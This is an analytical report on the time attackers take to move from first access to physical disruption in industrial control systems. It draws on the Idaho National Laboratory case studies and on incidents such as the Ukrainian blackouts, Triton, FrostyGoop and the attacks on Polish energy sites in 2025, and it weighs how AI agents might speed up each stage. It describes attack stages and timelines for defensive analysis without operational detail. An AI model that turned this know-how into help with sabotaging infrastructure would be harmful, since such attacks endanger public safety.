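# How far AI agents could shorten intrusions into industrial control systems

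## What is an intrusion into an industrial control system, and how is its length measured?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers and devices that runs a physical process, such as a substation, a refinery or a water plant. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into that equipment or the networks that lead to it. Many intruders want only information and leave the process alone. A small number have gone on to cut off power, stop production or wreck machinery, and they often needed months after first gaining access to do so. During those months, the victim could have found and removed them. Capable AI systems might now shorten that period, and how much depends on what attackers spend it doing.

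### What the equipment does

A simple control system might keep a water tank about half full. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the reading with the target, called the set point, and switches a pump on or off. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The sensor, controller and actuator form a control loop. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its 2023 guide to the subject that these loops run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes.

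The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers with little human attention. Operators watch the process and change set points on screens called human-machine interfaces. Engineers write and change the PLC's program on an engineering workstation, often an ordinary Windows computer. When equipment is spread over a wide area, as along a pipeline or across a power grid, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects readings from every site in one control centre and sends commands back.

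Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites typically also have a safety system, a separate set of controllers and sensors that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from the everyday controls so that a fault in one could not disable the other, but some newer designs let the two communicate. Assante and Lee (2015) warn in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a paper for the training organisation SANS, that putting both on one network greatly reduces the effort an attacker needs and gives defenders fewer chances to notice the attack.

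Industrial control systems are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and run physical processes. Office information technology (IT) is managed mainly to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and a technician who suspects a fault can usually restart the machine. In a plant, according to NIST, human safety comes first and the process second, and restarting a machine may be unacceptable. Operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Components stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in an office, and some run operating systems that no longer receive security fixes. Many have too little memory or computing power for security software, and some cannot log errors.

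These differences have opposing effects on the length of an intrusion. Old, rarely updated equipment with poor logs lets an intruder stay unnoticed. But the equipment is also unfamiliar and delicate. Assante and Lee point out that merely exploring an OT network can accidentally knock out communications, which exposes the intruder. Knowing the equipment is also not enough to predict a command's physical effects. A PLC's program may show that output 12 switches off when input 3 reaches 80 without showing that output 12 is a pump, or what happens downstream when the pump stops. NIST observes that predicting such effects often requires OT experts to talk to experts in the particular process. An attacker who wants a chosen effect needs some of the same knowledge. This report uses "process comprehension" to mean learning how a plant's physical process behaves well enough to predict the effect of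 a command.

The boundary between IT and OT is not always clear. Garcia Gonzalez and Bergeron (2024), in *Guarding the Grid*, drew up a reference layout of a typical site for the research organisation MITRE, with equipment arranged in levels from the office down to the industrial process. Nine of its 20 asset types were hybrids, open to attack techniques from more than one domain. The date an intruder "reached OT" therefore depends on where the investigator draws the line. The security company Dragos (2026) complains that firms keep filing OT incidents as "IT only" because the affected workstations and operator screens ran Windows. Such incidents can be missing from the OT record altogether.

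### From kill chain to seven stages

Assante and Lee adapted their model from the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of the steps in an office network intrusion that three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. The term "kill chain" comes from military planning. In this model, an attacker has to complete every step, so a defender who blocks one stops the attack. Assante and Lee thought the list was a good foundation but a poor fit for control systems, because breaking in does not by itself let an attacker cause a planned physical effect. They therefore split the campaign into two stages.

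Stage 1 is close to ordinary espionage. The attacker researches the target (planning), chooses a way in and readies the tools (preparation), enters the network (cyber intrusion), sets up a reliable channel back to it (management and enablement), and then moves through the network, collects information and strengthens its foothold. Stage 1 ends when the attacker has broken the security of the control system itself. Stage 2 is the attack on the industrial process. The attacker develops an attack tailored to this one installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment (validation), and then carries it out.

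A long gap can separate the two stages, because development and testing take time. Most of that work happens out of the victim's sight, on the attacker's own premises and with stolen data. Assante and Lee think only a brazen attacker would experiment on the live plant. One of their two case studies is Havex, malicious software that gathered control-system information from thousands of sites over at least three years. It succeeded at Stage 1 but had shown no sign of Stage 2 when they wrote. The other is Stuxnet, which reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It went through both stages.

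Two stages are too coarse for asking where the time goes. Seven serve better, and each corresponds to some part of the original model.

| Stage | Where it falls in Assante and Lee's model |
|---|---|
| Preparation before access | Stage 1: planning and preparation |
| First access | Stage 1: cyber intrusion |
| Movement through the IT network | Stage 1: management and enablement, then spreading and collecting |
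| Crossing into OT | The end of Stage 1 |
| Learning the process | Late Stage 1 and early Stage 2 |
| Building and testing the means of disruption | Stage 2: development and validation |
| Acting | Stage 2: the attack on the control system |

The 2015 model spreads the work of learning the industrial process across collection in Stage 1 and development in Stage 2. This table gives it a separate row because it takes a different skill from moving through a network, so automation may affect it differently.

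The stages in the table can overlap in real intrusions, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total. Company networks hold a good deal of engineering information, so an attacker can start learning the process long before touching any OT, and can build the attack on their own equipment while leaving their access unused. Some attackers can also skip stages. According to Assante and Lee, an ICS component connected directly to the internet, or information stolen from a supplier, can make Stage 1 against the victim unnecessary. The length also depends on the attacker's aim. Denying operators the use of their system is much easier than making the process do something chosen in advance, although even crude disruption needs some testing. An attacker who only wants a crude stoppage can therefore spend far less time on learning and building than one who wants to damage a particular machine.

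An intrusion can also involve more than one group. Dragos, which Lee co-founded and runs, still sorts attackers by the 2015 model. In February 2026 it moved a group it calls VOLTZITE up to Stage 2, after seeing the group investigate which conditions would make a process shut down. Another group, SYLVANITE, breaks into networks and hands its access over to VOLTZITE. It makes sense to time such an operation from the earliest entry by any group involved, because counting from the handover would leave out time when the victim could have detected an intruder.

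### Three clocks

An invented example shows how the measurements differ. A group attacks a water utility in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The group picks the utility and starts gathering public information about it |
| 3 March | It enters the office network |
| 21 April | It crosses into the OT network |
| 21 July | It understands the process and has built and tested its means of disruption |
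| 1 September | It stops the pumps |
| 11 September | Investigators looking into the outage discover the intrusion |

Preparation time is the time the attacker spends working before first entering the victim's network. In this case it was 49 days, from 13 January to 3 March. Time to impact runs from first access to the first disruptive action, and was 182 days, from 3 March to 1 September. Time to detection runs from first access to discovery by the victim or an outside party. It was 192 days because the utility at first mistook the outage for a fault.

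The group spent 140 of the 182 days working. From 21 July it had everything it needed and waited 42 days, perhaps for a political moment or an order. An outsider who knew only the dates of entry and outage could not tell how much of the time was spent waiting.

Suppose instead that a government agency had warned the utility on 16 June, and the utility had shut the intruders out. The time to detection would be 105 days, and there would be no time to impact to record. Figures for time to impact therefore come only from attacks that succeeded. Slower attackers are probably more likely to be caught before they cause an impact, in which case the recorded times make the typical attempt look quicker than it was.

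The boundary between preparation time and time to impact can also mislead. If the group had stolen the plant's drawings from a contractor and finished its building and testing before the first entry on 3 March, time to impact would have been weeks or months shorter. The group would have worked no faster, but the same work would have counted as preparation. Preparation is also the hardest of the three periods to date. Much of it is reading public material, which leaves no trace at the victim, so an investigator may never learn when it began.

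### Two meanings of "dwell time"

Published reports rarely use these three names. They use "dwell time" instead, with different meanings. *Why OT Defenses Often Start Too Late*, an article by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on joint work with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, uses the term for the period between the first compromise and disruptive activity. This is time to impact, and it averaged about 185 days. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, uses the term for the period from compromise to detection (Kutscher, 2024, *M-Trends 2024*). This is time to detection, and its median was 14 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

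The two figures time different things, so the gap of about 170 days between them does not show how long before the damage victims find intruders. They also cover different populations. Unit 42 and its partners looked at more than two decades of incidents affecting OT, most of which began in IT, while Mandiant's figure covers a single year of investigations in more than 16 industries. Finally, one figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull upward, and the other is a median, which such cases hardly change.

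The median time to detection can change even if attackers work at the same speed. It rose globally from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes this largely to the number of espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases Mandiant handled, two categories in which the median was 122 days. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, lowers the median. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim. The two meanings of dwell time give nearly the same length in these cases, because the ransom note ends both periods at almost the same moment.

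A third figure falls somewhere between the two. Dragos reports an average dwell time of 42 days for ransomware in OT environments, and Lee contrasts it with the five days that organisations with a comprehensive view of their OT took to detect and contain such incidents. This comparison suggests that the 42 days measure how long defenders take to detect and contain ransomware, rather than how long criminals need to cause a stoppage.

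### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal set by a person, with little further direction, by choosing a step, running a software tool, reading the result and deciding what to try next. It could save an attacker time by doing tasks faster than a person would and by working on many tasks or targets at once. It could also supply knowledge that would otherwise require a specialist, which matters in a field where few people understand both networks and, say, water treatment. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), drawing on more than 750 incidents, describes all three effects in attacks on office IT. In one case, an insider used their company's AI assistant to target systems that would probably have been beyond the insider's skills. Mandiant also sees attackers gaining productivity from AI, especially in early phases such as researching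 targets and deceiving staff. In the invented timeline, most of that work comes before 3 March, so speeding it up would shorten the preparation but not the 182 days.

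## How long have past intrusions taken?

The best public record of how long such intrusions last is a set of 27 case studies by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The Department of Energy funded them through its Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment (CyOTE) programme. The average of about 185 days that Unit 42 published comes from this set, but a few very long campaigns pull it up. In the case studies that give a usable total, about half of the attackers reached their impact within roughly two months.

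### How the laboratory builds a case study

The laboratory calls each case study a Precursor Analysis Report. Its analysts use public accounts to break one attack down into techniques from MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour in industrial control systems. They put the techniques in their likely order and pick a "triggering event", usually the moment when the disruption became visible. This event is day zero, and they date everything else in days before or after it. For each technique they also list its observables, the traces that staff or monitoring tools could have detected.

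Idaho National Laboratory's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015* (2022) treats the blackout of 23 December 2015, when intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers, as the triggering event. It lists ten techniques the intruders used before it and dates the earliest to May 2014, 575 days before the blackout.

Some of this is inference, because nobody had published a technical account of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest US pipeline for refined fuel, when the laboratory wrote *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022). The analysts instead drew on techniques that earlier research had linked to the same ransomware. An observable in this dataset is a trace that a technique would normally leave, whether or not anyone found it.

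The published summaries of the set disagree on the years covered and the number of techniques. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Insights*, a web page for exploring the data, gives the years as 2006 to 2023 and counts about 15 techniques per attack before the impact. The *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), which the laboratory worked on with Siemens and Palo Alto Networks, covers 2000 to 2022 and counts 13 techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*. *CyOTE Insights* also advertises 22 years of attack history, which fits 2000 to 2022 better than 2006 to 2023.

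Repeated techniques may explain the gap between 13 and 15. *Night Dragon Campaign (2007 to 2011)* (2022), the laboratory's report on a spying campaign against oil companies, identifies 19 different techniques but counts 23 before the triggering event, because the intruders used some more than once.

*Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment (CyOTE)*, a fact sheet for executives (Honas, 2024), agrees with the joint report on the years and the 13 techniques, but it gives 150 observable events per attack before the impact, compared with the joint report's 430. The 430 follows from the totals, because 82.8% of 14,039 observable events, divided among 27 attacks, is about 430. The 150 may be a median or an older count. The fact sheet also puts the average time to "detect, investigate, and remediate" at 254 days. That equals the 185 days before impact plus the average disruption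 of 69 days, so it is not an independent measurement of time to detection.

All the summaries give 185 days. The 82.8% also comes from them, and is the share of catalogued observables that fall before the impact. Palo Alto Networks describes it as 82.8% of "adversary activity", which could be misread as a share of the attackers' time. Two cases show how little the figure has to do with how long an intrusion took. The laboratory's *Kansas Water Utility Insider Cyber Attack 2019* (2022) describes a former employee who logged in to a water plant's controls one evening and shut down its treatment process within minutes. There, 56 of the 58 observables (97%) fall before the triggering event. In the Ukrainian case, which had 575 days of lead-up, 48 of 86 (56%) do.

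The percentage also gives most weight to the attacks that analysts catalogued in most detail. The laboratory's *Conti Ransomware Attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE) of Ireland 2021* lists 1,185 observables, while its *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), about a Saudi refinery, lists 46. The Irish attack therefore counts about 26 times as much as the refinery attack.

### The totals, case by case

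The table gives the laboratory's totals for eight attacks by states, criminals and an insider, and then for three more ransomware cases.

| Attack | Reported time to impact | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian electricity distributors, 2015 | 575 days | A phishing email in May 2014 |
| Ukrenergo, Ukraine's grid operator, 2016 | 300 days | Access in "early 2016" |
| Thyssenkrupp steel mill, Germany, 2014 | 120 days | Authorities never published exact dates or named the victim |
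| Petro Rabigh refinery, Saudi Arabia (Triton), 2017 | At least 90 days | Access "by May 2017" |
| Ukrainian energy provider (Industroyer2), 2022 | At least 51 days | Defenders stopped the attack before any impact |
| New Cooperative, US grain business, 2021 | 15 days | The laboratory calls this likely |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | 9 days | Access on 29 April, ransom note on 7 May, which is eight days |
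| Kansas water utility, US, 2019 | Minutes | A former employee whose login still worked |
| JBS Foods, meat producer, 2021 | 75 days | Plants in four countries stopped for at least a day |
| PEMEX, Mexico's state oil company, 2019 | 60 days | The company said its operations continued |
| Irish health service, 2021 | 57 days | The attack hit office IT |

If the Kansas case counts as zero days, the first eight rows add up to 1,160 days, with a mean of 145. The two Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016 account for 875 of those days, three quarters of the total. The median is about 70 days, the midpoint between Industroyer2 at 51 and Triton at 90. Adding the last three rows lowers the mean to 123 days and the median to 60.

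An average over these cases is misleading because it mixes attackers with different aims. Five of the cases were sabotage attempts by people who had studied a particular grid, refinery or steel mill, and these took 227 days on average. The five ransomware cases took 43 days on average, and the insider took minutes. A forecast based on 185 days would be about four times too long for ransomware and only about a third as long as the intrusion behind the 2015 blackout.

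One row does not strictly belong because the attack, covered in the laboratory's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022*, never reached its impact. The 51 days listed are the least the attackers would have needed. Without this row, the mean of the remaining seven is 158 days and the median is 90.

The sabotage cases are weak evidence that attackers are getting faster, although the times fell from 575 days in 2015 to 300 in 2016, 90 in 2017 and 51 in 2022. The German attack of 2014 took 120 days, less than either of the next two attacks. The attackers in the 2022 case, Industroyer2, reused part of the malware from the 2016 attack on Ukrenergo, so some of their development work dated from before the 51 days began. The 90-day figure for Triton, the 2017 case, is also disputed.

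### Where the clock starts and stops

The 575-day figure for Ukraine assumes that the attackers got in through one email. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a distributor received a phishing message on 12 May 2014 as part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration. The analysts judged that phishing probably gave the attackers their first access, but nobody has shown that this message led to the blackout 19 months later. The figure is also approximate, since 12 May 2014 is 590 days before the blackout. A second wave of phishing reached a distributor in western Ukraine at the end of March 2015, about 267 days before the blackout. Using 267 days instead of 575 cuts the mean of the eight cases from 145 days to about 107 and leaves the median unchanged.

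For Triton, the dates of first access and first disruption are both uncertain. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders were inside the refinery's IT network by May 2017, at least 90 days before the shutdown on 4 August. Other accounts put the first access years earlier, which would place the case near the top of the table. The malware had also halted the refinery by accident on 2 June, but engineers blamed a mechanical fault. If that accident counts as the first disruptive action, the period falls from 90 days to 27, and the median of the eight cases would be 39 days. If the access began years earlier and the August date stands, the median would be about 85 days.

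The dates for the 2016 and 2014 attacks are also imprecise. *Industroyer Targeting Ukraine Electric Power Transport Utility (Ukrenergo) 2016* dates first access only to early 2016. Counting back 300 days from the outage on 17 December gives 21 February, but any date from January to March would give between 261 and 351 days. *Cyber Attack on Thyssenkrupp Blast Furnace 2014* relies on a German government report that gave no exact dates and did not name the company. Others identified Thyssenkrupp, partly because it had announced that a large furnace would be offline for several weeks.

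Some case studies give more than one total for the same attack. *LockerGoga Ransomware Attack on Norsk Hydro 2019* (2022), about a Norwegian aluminium producer, puts the first access 90 days before the ransomware ran, when the criminals sent an email with an infected attachment. But an employee probably opened the attachment only two to three weeks before the attack, and the criminals were not inside the network until then. The case study's summary gives a third figure, 30 days.

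The gap is wider still in *WannaCry Ransomware Attack on Renault-Nissan 2017* (2022). WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself from computer to computer, and the carmaker stopped five plants because of it. The laboratory's timeline begins 60 days before the attack, when Microsoft released a fix for the weakness that WannaCry used. It puts initial access on 14 April, when information about the weakness became public, and lists this as 26 days before the attack, although it was 28. Elsewhere, the case study puts initial access on 12 May, the day of the attack. Neither earlier date involves an intruder in Renault-Nissan's network, so the time to impact was probably a matter of hours.

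Estimates like these come to look more certain as others reuse them. *EKANS Ransomware Attack on Honda* (2022) contains no victim's account, because no victim had published one, and could place access only between 180 days and one day before the attack. It also gave the earliest date as January 2020, which is at most 159 days before. *Assessing Ransomware Activity in Operational Technology Environments Using Bayesian Networks* (Weaver and Maccarone, 2022) then plotted the time from access to impact for three of the laboratory's cases, with Honda at 180 days, WannaCry at 26 and Colonial Pipeline at nine. On the laboratory's own evidence, Honda's figure is the upper end of a very wide range and WannaCry's should be close to zero.

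A few other totals are ranges or measure something else:

- In *Ryuk Ransomware Attack on Universal Health Services 2020*, on a US hospital chain, the laboratory gives a window of "30 days to two hours".
- In *Remote Access Attack on Oldsmar Water Treatment Facility 2021* (2022), on a plant in Florida, it speaks of minutes of warning, though an operator saw the first remote session five and a half hours before someone changed the chemical dose. Later accounts have questioned whether there was an intruder at all.
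- In *Havex Malware in a U.S. Manufacturing Facility 2014* (2022), the timeline reaches back 120 or 335 days depending on the way in. The software was a spying tool, and the disruption was an accident of its scanning.
- The Night Dragon case study has a lead-up of roughly three years, for an invented firm that stands in for the real victims, and it ends in the theft of data.

Night Dragon affects the average most. If the laboratory counted the whole three years, this one case contributes about 40 of the 185 days, and the other 26 cases average about 150. Neither Night Dragon nor Havex aimed to disrupt anything, so their lengths are weak evidence of how long sabotage takes.

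These seven cases and the 11 in the table make up 18 of the 27. With the laboratory's shortest figure for each case, the mean is 143 days and the median is 54. With its longest, the mean is 175 days and the median is about 68. The choice of dates changes the mean by a month but the median by only two weeks, so the median of roughly two months is the more robust summary of the documented record.

### Comparing the figures from security companies

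Dragos's 42-day average for ransomware in OT environments in 2025, which seems to measure the time to detection and containment, is almost the same as the 43-day mean time to impact of the five ransomware cases above. With only five cases, some of the agreement is luck. But ransomware's time to impact is close to its time to detection and containment, and together the figures suggest that these attacks normally take a few weeks.

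Mandiant's median times to detection for 2025, 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, give a rough idea of a slow saboteur's risk of being caught. By the laboratory's dates, the attackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts stayed hidden for more than twice the espionage median. Many attackers who took that long would presumably have lost their access before they could do any damage.

### Where intrusions begin

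Palo Alto Networks reports that about 70% of attacks that affect OT start in IT. Help Net Security gives "over 70%" and presents the figure separately from the results on the 27 incidents, so it may rest on other data. It also quotes Xu Zou, a senior vice-president at Palo Alto Networks, who places the same 70% at the "network edge", where office and plant networks meet, rather than in the office network itself. The share also depends on which incidents count as attacks on OT. Including attacks that hit only IT, such as the one on the Irish health service, raises it.

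Of the 11 attacks in the table, only the one on the Kansas water plant is known to have begun directly in OT, and it was over in minutes. The events at Oldsmar, where remote access led straight to the operators' screen, took hours. Both cases suggest that much of the time in longer intrusions is spent getting from the office network to the plant network. But the Kansas intruder had also learned the process as an employee, and the time to impact doesn't include that learning. He had left the utility only about two months earlier and had monitored the plant remotely as part of his job, SecurityWeek reported.

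### Which intrusions the record leaves out

This dataset includes only intrusions that somebody discovered and described publicly in enough detail to reconstruct and, with few exceptions, only those the attacker completed. In *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents*, Idaho National Laboratory notes that most attacks on industrial control systems never become public. The CyOTE programme combines the 27 incidents with expert judgement in its model of attacker behaviour because public data are limited, according to its page *Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment*.

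Gaps in the record bias the figures in opposite directions. Defenders probably stop more of the slow attackers, which makes the recorded times too short. But investigators seldom examine quick, crude tampering at a small utility as closely as they do a national blackout. The Kansas case became well documented partly because prosecutors brought charges. If many similar cases went unpublished, the recorded times are too long.

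Start dates are also uncertain. Investigators can date an entry only from surviving evidence, so if old logs are gone, the intrusion looks shorter than it was. When analysts treat the earliest suspicious email as the entry, as they did for Ukraine and Norsk Hydro, the intrusion looks longer. Public data are not enough to tell which error is larger.

The case studies also carry a notice that the laboratory has not updated them since publication and that the department has approved no further funding. The latest attack they cover dates from 2022 or 2023, depending on the summary, before AI agents could carry out long series of tasks with little supervision. These durations are therefore a baseline for intrusions that people ran themselves.

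## Where did the time go in the best-documented cases?

Eight campaigns are documented publicly well enough to show, at least in part, which of the seven stages took the most time. In most of them, the attackers were inside for months and the final action lasted hours. Those months are hard to divide among the stages because investigators can usually date only the earliest surviving trace, a few later ones and the disruption. They can rarely tell when the attackers crossed from IT into OT, and almost never when they built and tested the attack.

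### Stuxnet

Time to impact is least useful for describing Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Security companies identified it in June 2010. Symantec later found an older version that was in circulation by 2007, and signs of preparation from 2005. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the malware on centrifuges like those at Natanz. Nobody has published the date when it first entered the plant or first damaged a machine, so the time between the two is unknown.

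Stuxnet needed little direction once it was inside the plant, so its makers must have learned how the process worked and built the means to disrupt it before first access. That work probably took years, and a complete log of the plant's network would have missed nearly all of it. If they had done it twice as fast, the time from first access to impact might not have changed.

### Ukraine's first blackout, 2015

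The 2015 attack on three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine was the first to receive a detailed public analysis by stage. Assante and Lee helped to fit it to their own kill chain in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The report dates the campaign from March to 23 December 2015 and puts first access more than six months before the outage, so between March and June. The 575-day total for this case is counted from the email of May 2014. After first access, nothing has a public date until about 3:30 in the afternoon of 23 December.

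The attackers moved through IT, crossed into OT and learned the process within that gap of six to nine months. E-ISAC and SANS rate the attackers' long study of the networks above their tools and technical expertise. Each of the three companies ran a different control system, so the attackers had to learn three. Power Magazine's *U.S. Cybersecurity Super Team Reveals How Attackers Prompted Ukraine Blackouts* (2016) reports that a US government team that went to Ukraine after the attack also thought extensive reconnaissance was probable. The team found that intruders had entered three other organisations without disrupting them. The attackers may therefore have spent those months on six victims, so the time per victim can't be worked out.

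How long the attackers spent on preparation and building is unknown. Nobody reported seeing reconnaissance before the first emails, but E-ISAC and SANS infer that it took place from how well the targets suited the plan. They are also highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment, because the rest of the operation was too professional for them to have relied on pure luck. They could not say when the testing happened.

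The attacks themselves were short, and all three began within 30 minutes of each other. The companies restored power in about six hours by sending engineers to the substations. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they were still running those substations by hand more than two months later.

### Ukrenergo, 2016

The second blackout hit Ukraine's grid operator almost a year after the first, but the attackers may have been inside its network for most of that year. Idaho National Laboratory puts first access at about 3 February 2016, after a round of phishing across the Ukrainian electricity sector. That is 318 days before the second blackout, although the case study counts 300, and only six weeks after the blackout of December 2015. The attackers either prepared the second campaign very quickly or started it before finishing the first.

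The next dated activity came on 1 December, when the attackers began the steps that gave them access to the control system of a single transmission substation outside Kyiv. They launched their malware just before midnight on 17 December. So about 302 of the 318 days passed before the first publicly dated step after entry, and the launch came 16 days after that step.

Those 16 days look fast because they exclude the time spent building the malware, Industroyer. It was the first malware known to have been designed specifically to attack an electricity grid, and it had a separate component for each of several communication protocols used in the electricity industry. Its developers had to write and test all of this before 17 December. No public source dates this work, which may account for much of the ten silent months. Some of it may also have happened before February and would then count as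 preparation.

The result was modest for the effort. Parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region lost power for just over an hour, compared with about six hours the year before. The laboratory thinks the attackers had a more serious aim, which was to make the grid unstable or unsafe when staff restored it by hand. If so, much of the development work went into an effect the attack never achieved.

### Triton, 2017

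At the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia, the attackers affected the plant within days of the first specific traces of their intrusion, then spent two months testing. Idaho National Laboratory dates those traces to about 23 May 2017, and by about 29 May the attackers had reached an engineering workstation in the refinery's control system. On 2 June their malware accidentally shut down one of the safety controllers, and the refinery stopped.

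Engineers from the refinery and the controllers' manufacturer investigated the shutdown and attributed it to a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after seven days with the attackers still in its network. Over the next two months, the attackers tested their software several times without interference. On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days, and it lost about $938,000 in revenue. A full public explanation of the malware did not appear until November.

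Of the 73 days counted from 23 May, 63 fell between the two shutdowns. Testing is therefore the longest stage that anyone can date, and the wrong diagnosis in June made it possible. With the right diagnosis, the refinery could have removed the attackers in June, and the case would probably have been recorded as a short accident.

Much of the malware must also have been built before the accident, since it could already affect a safety controller ten days after the first specific traces. The attackers may not have finished even by August. The controllers stopped the refinery because a check on their own program had failed, so the attackers may not have intended a shutdown. Dragos believes the attackers' approach could have caused major damage and deaths.

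The security company FireEye reported that the attackers spent almost a year in the target's networks before they reached the workstation that controls the safety system. This figure probably describes a second facility, where FireEye had found the same group at work, though it is often attached to the Saudi attack. Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active researchers warn* quotes it in a passage that could be taken to describe the Saudi attack, while Tripwire ties it to the second facility. The attackers spent their time there moving quietly through IT and crossing into OT. At the refinery, if they really entered in May, the same two stages took less than a month. The same group was behind both intrusions, so its skill does not explain the difference.

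### Ukraine's grid, April 2022

Of the Ukrainian attacks, Industroyer2 has the least detailed record of when each stage happened. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the attackers had access to the energy company's office network by 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. They planned the blackout for the afternoon of 8 April, 50 days later (the laboratory counts 51). They moved into OT at some unknown point in between.

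The malware shows that the attackers also learned the network in that time. It contained details of eight particular high-voltage substations, which they could hardly have had without studying the company's systems. They also customised it for this victim, although they reused part of the 2016 malware. They moved through the network, crossed into the control network, learned how it was set up and finished building the malware within seven weeks, but no evidence shows how long each step took.

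The timing of the last stage is documented more precisely than in any other case. The first visible step came at 3:58 p.m., and the attackers had scheduled the blackout for 5:10 p.m., 72 minutes later. Staff at the company, Ukraine's national incident-response team and the security firm ESET stopped the attack. If it had succeeded, it could have cut power to more than two million people, about nine times as many as in 2015.

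### Ukraine's grid, October 2022

Six months later the same line of attackers did cause an outage, and this case divides into stages more clearly than any other. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, describe an intrusion that Mandiant investigated at an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation in Ukraine. US and other government indictments have linked the Sandworm group to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

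The earliest trace of the intrusion dates from June 2022, but Mandiant could not establish how Sandworm got in, so first access may have been earlier. The group may then have had access to the system that supervises the victim's substations for up to three months before the outage on 10 October, so it may have crossed into OT as early as about 10 July. One of the files the group used is dated 23 September, 17 days before the outage. Proska and colleagues conclude that the group may have developed the OT part of the attack in about two months.

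Taking the upper limit of three months as the true figure gives this breakdown:

- The group spent between 10 and 39 days in the IT network, depending on when in June it arrived.
- Learning the process and building the means of disruption took about 75 days together.
- The group had the finished means for about 17 days and apparently did not use it.

Learning and building would then account for 57% to 74% of the total time. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the date of one file, and investigators could not recover the others. If the group finished other parts after 23 September, the building took longer and the pause was shorter.

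The outage happened on the first of several days of missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine, including the victim's city. Mandiant does not say how many people lost power or for how long. Two days later the group wiped data in the victim's IT network but left the control system untouched, which Proska and colleagues thought could point to poor coordination between separate teams.

### Heating in Lviv, January 2024

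The heating attack in Lviv has more dated traces than most cases, but also the longest gap between them. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) published the dates for Dragos in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, with help from Ukraine's security service. The attackers may have entered the heating company's network on 17 April 2023 and were active there on 20 and 26 April. The next traces are from 30 November and 14 December. The attack began late in the evening of 22 January 2024, 280 days after the possible entry.

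The public record has no dated trace of the attackers for the 218 days from 26 April to 30 November, which make up 78% of the total time. The attackers caused their impact 53 days after that gap ended. The record also has no date for a crossing into OT, and the company had not separated its office equipment well from the controllers, so the crossing may barely have been a separate stage.

The timeline in *Cold Reality* (O'Meara, Ahlers and Pahl, 2024) shows that somebody uploaded the malware, FrostyGoop, to a public repository of malicious software on 30 October 2023, during the silence. A version of the tool therefore existed at least 84 days before the attack. Graham and colleagues also think, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had already used it on similar controllers elsewhere. So the attackers may have built most or all of the tool before they resumed work at the victim in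 November.

The attackers caused the controllers to report wrong measurements, and the heating failed in freezing weather. Dragos says that the outage affected more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days. Ukraine's security service told The Record that it affected more than 600 households and that the company quickly restored service. An apartment building can hold dozens of households, so Dragos's count could be dozens of times larger, but even that would make this a local event.

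### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck many Polish energy sites, and the timelines differed greatly from site to site. CERT Polska (2026), the national incident-response team, described all but one of the sites in January 2026. It published its account of the remaining plant in August, after an investigation of more than three months.

The largest target was a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the intruders' first activity there dates from between March and May 2025, seven to ten months before the attack. They spread their work over several months, mostly during office hours, and focused particularly on the industrial control systems. This first phase ended in July, and new activity followed late in the year. CERT Polska thinks the same group was behind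 both phases but could not fully confirm it.

Building the destructive program took very little of that time. The program carries a creation date of 26 December, three days before the attack. The plant's security software blocked it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers prepared a slightly changed version within hours, but that failed too, and the heat supply continued. The months went into moving through the IT network and collecting information, with a pause in between, and the attack only damaged some data.

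Attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms on the same day. The earliest surviving traces are from 8 December at some sites and 25 December at others, but the attackers erased the records of their entry, so the date of first access is unknown. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity.

The shortest timeline was at a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* dates the first traces of the intrusion to 18 December. The attackers reached the plant's OT through a wind farm they had already entered, without passing through the plant's office network. They studied the plant until 25 December. On 29 December they were active from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. and stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators got the plant running again quickly,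 and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

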